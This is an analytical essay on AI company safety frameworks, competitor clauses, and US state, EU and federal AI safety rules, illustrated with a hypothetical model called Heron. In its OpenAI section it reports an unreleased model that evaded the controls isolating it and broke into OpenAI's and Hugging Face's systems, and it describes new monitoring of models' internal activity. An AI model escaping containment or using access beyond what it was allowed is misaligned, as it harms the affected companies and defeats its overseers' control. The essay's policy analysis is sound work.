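In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the tasks the policy named for testing whether a model could act on its own. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have underestimated the model. In one area, the tests were not designed with the sixfold margin for growth in training computation that the policy called for.

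Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe, and there is no sign that they did. In response, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict margins with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can always resolve a breach by changing the rule, and outsiders have difficulty telling whether the change fixes a flawed rule or weakens a commitment.

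In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stronger protections but also narrowed the security standard that came with them, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

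### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's central promise remained in its policy through these revisions until 2026. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise concerned the risk from Anthropic's own models, regardless of what other companies did. If Heron's developers had made the same promise and their filters had proved inadequate, they would have had to stop, even if a competitor was selling an equally dangerous model.

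From October 2024, the promise had one qualification, a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning this structure. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had added safeguards when in doubt, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to put the most demanding safeguards in place alone, most clearly protection against the best state hackers.

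These reasons support different conclusions. Ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite thresholds, but not by itself a reason for dropping a promise to pause, and Anthropic had until then handled it by assuming the worst. Political inaction matters mainly because of the third reason, since Anthropic had counted on governments to help with whatever it could not do alone. The third reason matters most, because if no company can meet a standard, a company that promises to stop until it does would have to stop for a long time.

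Anthropic could have avoided that outcome by setting easy standards. Its 2023 policy had left the safeguards for higher capability levels largely undefined, so the company could have defined them as measures it already had. It considered this but decided that it would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it set out a table that listed its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry at each capability threshold.

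For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic expects its own measures to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. At more dangerous levels, its plans for itself differ from its recommendations. In the July 2026 version of its policy, the next threshold covers models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models well enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get past the filters reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. For itself, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers.

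The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is widest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer be able to make a strong argument that nobody, including a hostile state, a malicious employee or the developer's own chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. The company plans ambitious security research, a central record of all important development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It expects to lead the industry but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Anthropic thus admits in the table that it may build systems under weaker protection than it believes they need.

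Anthropic replaced the old promise with reporting duties. It sets public goals for its safety work, and every three to six months it must publish an assessment of the total risk from its models, including whether the benefits justify that risk. Its record so far is good. It published a first assessment in February and its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding ways around its filters that could match everything outside participants in its reward scheme could find. The company had said it was only moderately confident of doing this. Such goals can bring real improvements, but missing them does not limit what the company may build.

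### Anthropic's competitor clauses in a race

The rewritten policy also has an appendix with three clauses about competitors. Two apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that reach the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is twice as fast as normal and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research for some time before meeting either condition.

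The first clause applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Suppose Heron's makers adopt the same clause and build a successor that can replace their research staff. Making it safe will take ten months. Their nearest rival is six months behind and keeps working at full speed while they wait, and they regard a lead of two months or less as insignificant. After four months of delay the lead has shrunk to two months, and the duty to wait ends with six months of safety work still to do. In general, if *L* is the lead, *m* the smallest lead that still counts as significant and *w* the time the safety work needs,

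required delay = *L* − *m* or *w*, whichever is smaller.

If the lead is no larger than *m*, the clause requires no delay. As in the race model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Real leads are short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The clause would therefore seldom apply, and any delay it did require would be short.

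The second clause applies when every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they do, and delay until it can. Under the third clause, which is broader but weaker, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but it need not delay anything in the meantime. The table applies the clauses to Heron's makers and two rivals.

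| Position of the two rivals | What Heron's makers must do |
|---|---|
| Both are six months behind | Delay for up to four months while they work on safety |
| Both are level, and both are demonstrably careful | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until they do |
| Both are level, but one is careless | Try to copy affordable improvements, with no duty to delay |
| Both are level, and nobody knows how careful they are | Use their own judgement, since the evidence for a duty to delay is missing |

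Under Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, one careless rival is enough to remove the company's duty to delay in a close race. The company therefore has no binding duty to stop in the situation that most worries the people who wanted a pause commitment.

The clauses also depend on information that companies hide from each other. Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell which case applies and will have to use its best judgement. It may be more cautious than the clauses require, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision, and it must publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules would at least require Anthropic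 to explain its decision, but its own officers would still make the judgement.

### The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Unlike Anthropic's clauses, which set out when it must do more because of its rivals, a clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out when it may do less. If another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area after rigorously confirming the facts. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

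The condition about overall risk is harder to apply than it looks. Heron's filters stop nine in ten would-be attackers from getting help. Suppose a rival sells an equally able model with filters that stop only half of them, and every attacker tries both models. If Heron's filters stop everyone the rival's do, anyone who gets past Heron's filters could also get help from the rival. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 5.5 in 1,000, and Heron's makers could relax their filters to stop only six in ten without changing it. But if the two sets of filters fail independently, some people the rival stops will get help from Heron, and the same relaxation raises the yearly chance from about 6 in 1,000 to about 7.3. Neither company could easily find out how much the two sets of filters overlap.

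Two companies with OpenAI's clause could not undercut each other indefinitely, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But both could lower their safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful developer. Having to admit the change publicly may be the more effective restraint, since few companies would want to announce that they had weakened their protection against biological weapons.

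Google DeepMind chose looser wording. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's, so an outsider would struggle to say what would count as a breach.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. Exemptions seem to spread between companies at least as easily as safeguards do. Competition gives companies a reason to copy both, but only exemptions save them money.

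### The charge of a broken promise

Critics of the February rewrite say that Anthropic broke its word. The promise to pause was valuable only because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. Anthropic's own history of the policy supports the critics. It says that in 2023 the company already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. Anthropic knew they might not and made the promise anyway. Employees may have joined, and officials may have held back from regulating, partly because of that promise.

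Anthropic replies that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It also says that it always presented the policy as a living document and changed it openly, before reaching the levels at which the old terms would have been hardest to meet. The openness counts somewhat in its favor, because a company that wanted only to escape its commitments could have kept the old wording and quietly reinterpreted it.

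Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much a careful company at the frontier improves other companies' conduct and how much it speeds them up. If other companies copy its safeguards and learn from its research, its absence would be a loss. If its models mainly provoke rivals to move faster, as Mowshowitz fears, a pause might slow the whole field. The evidence on imitation gives Anthropic's view some support, but no study has measured how much its models speed up rivals. The argument that a lone pause is harmful justifies abandoning the promise more than it excuses having made it. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and a promise that allowed for it from the start would have won the company less credit.

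In late 2026, Anthropic did more than its revised policy required. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, the match between how a model behaves and what its developers intend. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

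Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the abilities of later models. These steps show that a leading company can slow down for weeks without a law or an agreement. They only mildly test the fear behind the rewrite, though, because the old promise could have required a pause of any length. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not. Without a commitment, people who rely on a company's choices have little basis for predicting which it will do.

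### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's 2025 framework still contained something like a pause commitment, and in August 2026 the company had to apply it. The framework has two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the upper one, Critical, could create a new kind of threat, such as by breaking into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

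On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some of the work and slowed the rest. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

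Eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused one type of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that examines a model's internal activity while the model runs and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20 percent more computation, and OpenAI made it compulsory when training its most capable models by trial and error.

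On 1 September, 25 days after the episode began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so, and set out the safeguards for releasing it.

OpenAI did take its threshold seriously. It acted on uncertain evidence, told the public, accepted delays and adopted a safeguard that uses a noticeable share of its computing power. This is roughly what supporters of if-then commitments hoped for. But OpenAI also decided how much work to stop, what an adequate safeguard was and when it had one. If a company commits to halt only until it specifies its own standard, it can resume as soon as it writes one down. An earlier review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already made this complaint. It found that the company had not said how certain it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't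 much of a commitment".

The break-in exposed a different weakness, which is that an if-then commitment gives no protection if the developer does not notice that its condition has been met. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A state laboratory that relied on the same tests could make the same mistake.

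OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's position on acting alone. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run of this type before continuing it. The fullest form of this documentation is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI regards that standard as an aspiration for now. By 1 December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it was calling for thresholds that would apply to all leading developers, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. It did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. The two companies that did most to develop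 voluntary frameworks now both say that voluntary restraint by a single company is not enough.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can judge whether a company keeps its promises only if people with inside knowledge can speak to them. The frameworks partly provide for this. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations and promises to work with outside evaluators where it thinks a model needs deeper testing. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations from retaliation, and not to use contracts that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

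On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

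The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

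Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. Nobody outside can tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed. Whoever is right, the dispute may leave employees unsure what they can tell an evaluator, in which case they will probably say less. The company also investigated the alleged breach itself and decided the penalty. Rules that protected communication with approved evaluators and let someone outside the company hear disputes would avoid that problem, but a company is unlikely to bind itself to them if its competitors do not.

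### A shared practice for dangerous discoveries

On 5 December 2026 the same two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, behaved much as the optimists would predict. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Both had told the US government before telling the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Each company also moved up its own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

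No statute required this procedure. Two competitors both held back, although each had much to gain from publicising a spectacular result, and the next developer to make such a discovery can follow their example. If other developers do the same and come to expect it of each other, the practice will be a safety norm in the full sense.

The circumstances were favourable, however. Security researchers have long waited to describe a flaw in public until they have warned those who can repair it, and the companies extended that custom. They lost little by withholding the details, as they could still announce the achievement and neither had to delay a product. Both also depend on the cryptography in question. Heron's filters are a harder case because they may drive away their makers' customers. Even in the cryptography case, the companies did not act entirely by themselves. They went to the government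 first, and only governments can make sure that banks, hospitals and ministries replace the weak algorithms in time. A company that found such a flaw alone would also face a harder decision, since a rival might find it a month later and publish.

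## How company practice passes into law and official agreements

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as the embarrassment it already risked in 2023. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

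In this way, a legislature can turn a voluntary document into a legal duty without settling the hard technical questions. Suppose Heron's makers promise in their framework to release a model only if its filters stop nine in ten would-be attackers. If they then release one whose filters stop only half, California's attorney general can sue them. To win, the attorney general needs only the framework and a test of the filters, not a theory of acceptable risk. If the makers had promised to stop only half, the same release would have been lawful. The state makes each developer follow a limit that the developer itself writes and applies.

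### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have added legal obligations and a yearly outside audit to the promises companies had made to the Biden administration (Fortune, 2024). It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned an expert report to guide the next attempt.

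The following year, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing suppliers. Anthropic became the first large AI company to support it, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and would legally require all of them to keep to those practices.

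Other states have had similar experiences. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. The strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce the risks of their models.

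Legislators may have copied the companies' practices because these had been tried and seemed to work, or because the companies defeated anything more demanding. The history of compulsory outside evaluation supports the second explanation. New York's legislators included such a requirement in an early version of their bill but removed it after fierce opposition. California's added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. Illinois kept one in its law, SB 315, so industry opposition doesn't always succeed. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree about a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months.

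Governments also influenced companies. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same few developers, academics and campaigners took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Union's code for AI developers. States also added security requirements to the model transparency law that Anthropic had proposed, which contained none, an omission that surprised CSIS.

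### Three versions of the duty

SB 53 applies its full duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must explain in its framework how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and whether it uses outside evaluators. It must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

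SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. It does make an undisclosed change risky, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Officials can't tell from a framework whether staff are following it, so the law depends heavily on employees who report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the group the Act protects. The main protections now cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices that Heron's filters are switched off may not be covered.

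In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general and ultimately a judge, rather than the developer, would have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition of amendments, which removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The final version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

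The EU reached a similar arrangement but started with legislation. Its AI Act requires, in broad terms, that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to fulfil those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

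Under the safety chapter, a developer writes its own criteria for accepting risks and divides each risk into tiers. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria, with a margin for error. CSIS notes that the code also requires outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts.

European officials have more power than American officials to act when they disagree with a developer. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's framework and a report on each model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require further safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

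| | Who chooses the acceptable risk | Who checks | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | State attorney general, with incident reports to the emergency office | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The developer | State attorney general and a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
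| EU Code of Practice | The developer, but the Commission can intervene under the AI Act | AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Code in use, with the Commission's powers starting in August 2026 |

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine for one violation is about ten minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that stood to gain a month's lead by breaking its framework could easily afford the Californian fine, though the publicity of a lawsuit might be too damaging.

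Fines for breaking one's own rules also give a company a reason to write vaguer ones. If Heron's makers write "nine in ten", a prosecutor can test the claim, whereas almost nothing would breach a promise of "appropriate filters". Their lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording, even if the safety staff who wrote the original framework wanted the number. A careful developer that makes precise commitments therefore faces more legal risk than a careless one that keeps them vague. A legislature could correct this by requiring numbers or by having a regulator reject frameworks that are too vague to test, but SB 53 does neither.

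### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the agreement between companies and government carries no fines. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

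Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop the model from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
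- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The part about hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The other layers resemble how large companies already audit their accounts.

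The Accord creates no legal duty or penalty, though it mentions that its measures might one day become laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

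The Accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

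The companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and in December each promised to put its own internal standards in place. Neither the Accord nor the timetable assigns a government body to write the minimum standards. Eight weeks is very little time for six rivals to negotiate a common text, so most will probably start from their existing safety frameworks and the documents they wrote to comply with SB 53.

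This is made more likely because each company will hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so the auditor will at first have only the company's existing rules to audit against. An auditor at Heron's makers could confirm that the filters were on and worked as described, but it would have no basis for objecting to a one-in-500 yearly chance of an attack unless someone had written down that this was too high.

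Even so, the timetable has some value. Industry opposition removed outside audit requirements from the New York and California bills, but six large companies have now promised such audits and set a date. If they keep the promise, their objections to a legal requirement will weaken, because they will already have paid for audits and found them bearable. If the standards turn out well, Congress could later adopt them, much as California adopted the companies' frameworks. The record of earlier White House pledges suggests some caution, because companies could show that they had fulfilled only about half of them on average.

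### How 50 casualties became a legal threshold

One numerical threshold passed from legislators to a company and back to legislators, and its purpose changed along the way. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let a court block an AI model that imminently threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) presented the threshold as the company's own suggestion, and many readers took it that way.

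California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute substantially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Novara Media quotes a nearly identical definition from Anthropic's draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company took the threshold directly from California law.

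The figures had changed several times before that. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and set its damage threshold at $500 million. In 2025 Wiener's new bill and the RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both used 100 casualties and $1 billion. CSIS found that the figure of 50 casualties first appeared in the final text of SB 53. New York and Illinois then adopted it, and a Massachusetts bill uses it too.

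| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Purpose of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Defines harm that developers must take reasonable care to prevent |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Defines harm for a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Defines risks that a framework must address |
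| RAISE Act in its final form | 50 | $1 billion | Defines risks that a framework must address |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Helps decide when a court may block a model |

State legislators therefore proposed both 100 and 50. CSIS does not attribute the reduction to any company, official or campaigner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes such thresholds as compromises between people worried about AI, who push for lower numbers, and the industry, which pushes for higher ones. By his account, the reduction was a concession to those worried about AI, since a lower number brings more dangers within the law. The outside evaluators were removed in the same final round of drafting, so the two changes may have been part of a trade.

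Both statutes cover only certain kinds of disaster. The first RAISE text covered harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harm from a model acting with little human involvement in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. SB 53 also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which New York added later. SB 53 excludes information already available in similar form, but only if the source isn't another AI model. Heron's makers can therefore use a textbook, but not a rival's model, as the baseline for showing that Heron adds no danger.

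Anthropic copied the number but gave it a different legal effect. In SB 53, a risk only has to clear a low bar to meet the definition, and the developer then only has to address it in its framework. In the draft bill, the consequence is a court order against the model, and the danger must also be imminent. Novara Media reports that officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe equally well. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had quoted a lower standard from the company's policy framework, under which governments could block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

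For a model like Heron, the word "imminent" matters much more than the number 50. Suppose an attack with Heron's help would kill 5,000 people, a hundred times the threshold. With the filters in place, the chance of such an attack is about one in 500 a year, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year. A judge would probably not call a one-in-500 yearly chance imminent, so the court could not block the model, even if the threshold were lowered from 50 people to five. A rule against any "significant" risk might well cover Heron, as might New York's abandoned rule against "unreasonable" risk.

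### Triggers and acceptable harm

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently isn't a problem. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, rejects this reading, arguing that a threshold for using one power does not mean smaller harms are acceptable.

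Neely is right about what a trigger means. Laws often reserve their most drastic remedies for the worst cases and deal with lesser harm in other ways. SB 53 uses 50 casualties to decide which risks a framework must cover, but it also requires developers to report any loss of control of a model that causes even one death or bodily injury. The EU's code also treats a single death as a serious incident. Anthropic's draft would keep liability under state law, according to Cimino, so the families of 49 victims could still sue.

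The figure is not a risk tolerance either, because it gives a severity without a likelihood. Unlike American aviation's limit on failures per flight-hour, which sets how safe an aircraft has to be, the phrase "more than 50 people" only defines which disasters count. Heron's makers could satisfy SB 53 while accepting a one-in-500 or a one-in-five chance of such a disaster, provided they published their approach honestly and followed it.

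In practice, though, the difference between a trigger and a tolerance depends on what else the government can do. A trigger of 50 leaves some protection for people threatened by a model that endangers 40, as long as officials have other ways to stop it. If the law removes those other ways, nobody can stop a model below the threshold in advance. TechSpot reports that under the draft no other federal department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

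Cimino replies that the new power would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls, and that the bill would not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. Those powers could cover some smaller dangers, but they are better suited to foreign threats than to a badly tested domestic model. Lawsuits are also possible, but only after people have been hurt. Critics who read the threshold as permission for smaller disasters misunderstood the definition, but their complaint about the surrounding clauses was reasonable.

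### The regulated company as drafter

In June, when Anthropic first asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse the company of seeking rules to lock in its own dominance. By October, it faced almost the opposite accusation, that it had written a law too weak to restrain it. Neely's more general worry is that a regulated party tends to set standards it can meet.

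The charge fails for the number, because elected legislators chose it and Anthropic copied it. The charge is much stronger for the procedure, most of which Anthropic designed. Under that procedure, as TechSpot describes it, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

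Several details of this procedure favour the developer. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Hashim's readers to expect them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, pointed out that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

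Anthropic has a fair reason for wanting a court involved. Officials could use the power to halt a model to punish a company they dislike, and in June the government had used export controls against two of Anthropic's own models. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. But the draft could protect companies from abuse without making a judge weigh only one side of the harm or letting evaluators certify themselves.

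Cimino compared the proposed procedure to urgent action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that American workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without warning the employer, and that AI needs at least the same speed because some of its failures can't be undone. Officials could then halt a model first and argue about it afterwards. The harm from a mistaken halt seems bearable if the order lasts only a few weeks, like the training delay Anthropic later chose for itself. The case for a demanding court test is stronger when a halt is long or indefinite.

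Neely also gives the best argument in Anthropic's favour, that an enforceable test does much more good than voluntary principles. If Heron's makers signed the White House Accord, whose principles are voluntary, and left their filters off, a judge would have nothing to apply, whereas Anthropic's draft would provide a definition, a procedure and a remedy.

This advantage is limited because only part of the test is precise. A judge could easily apply the threshold of 50, but would also have to decide how likely a disaster was, whether it was imminent and whether some other measure would prevent it. The evidence would come largely from an evaluator that the developer chose and paid. Mowshowitz notes that this evaluator might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Still, a court decision would produce public reasons that later judges could build on.

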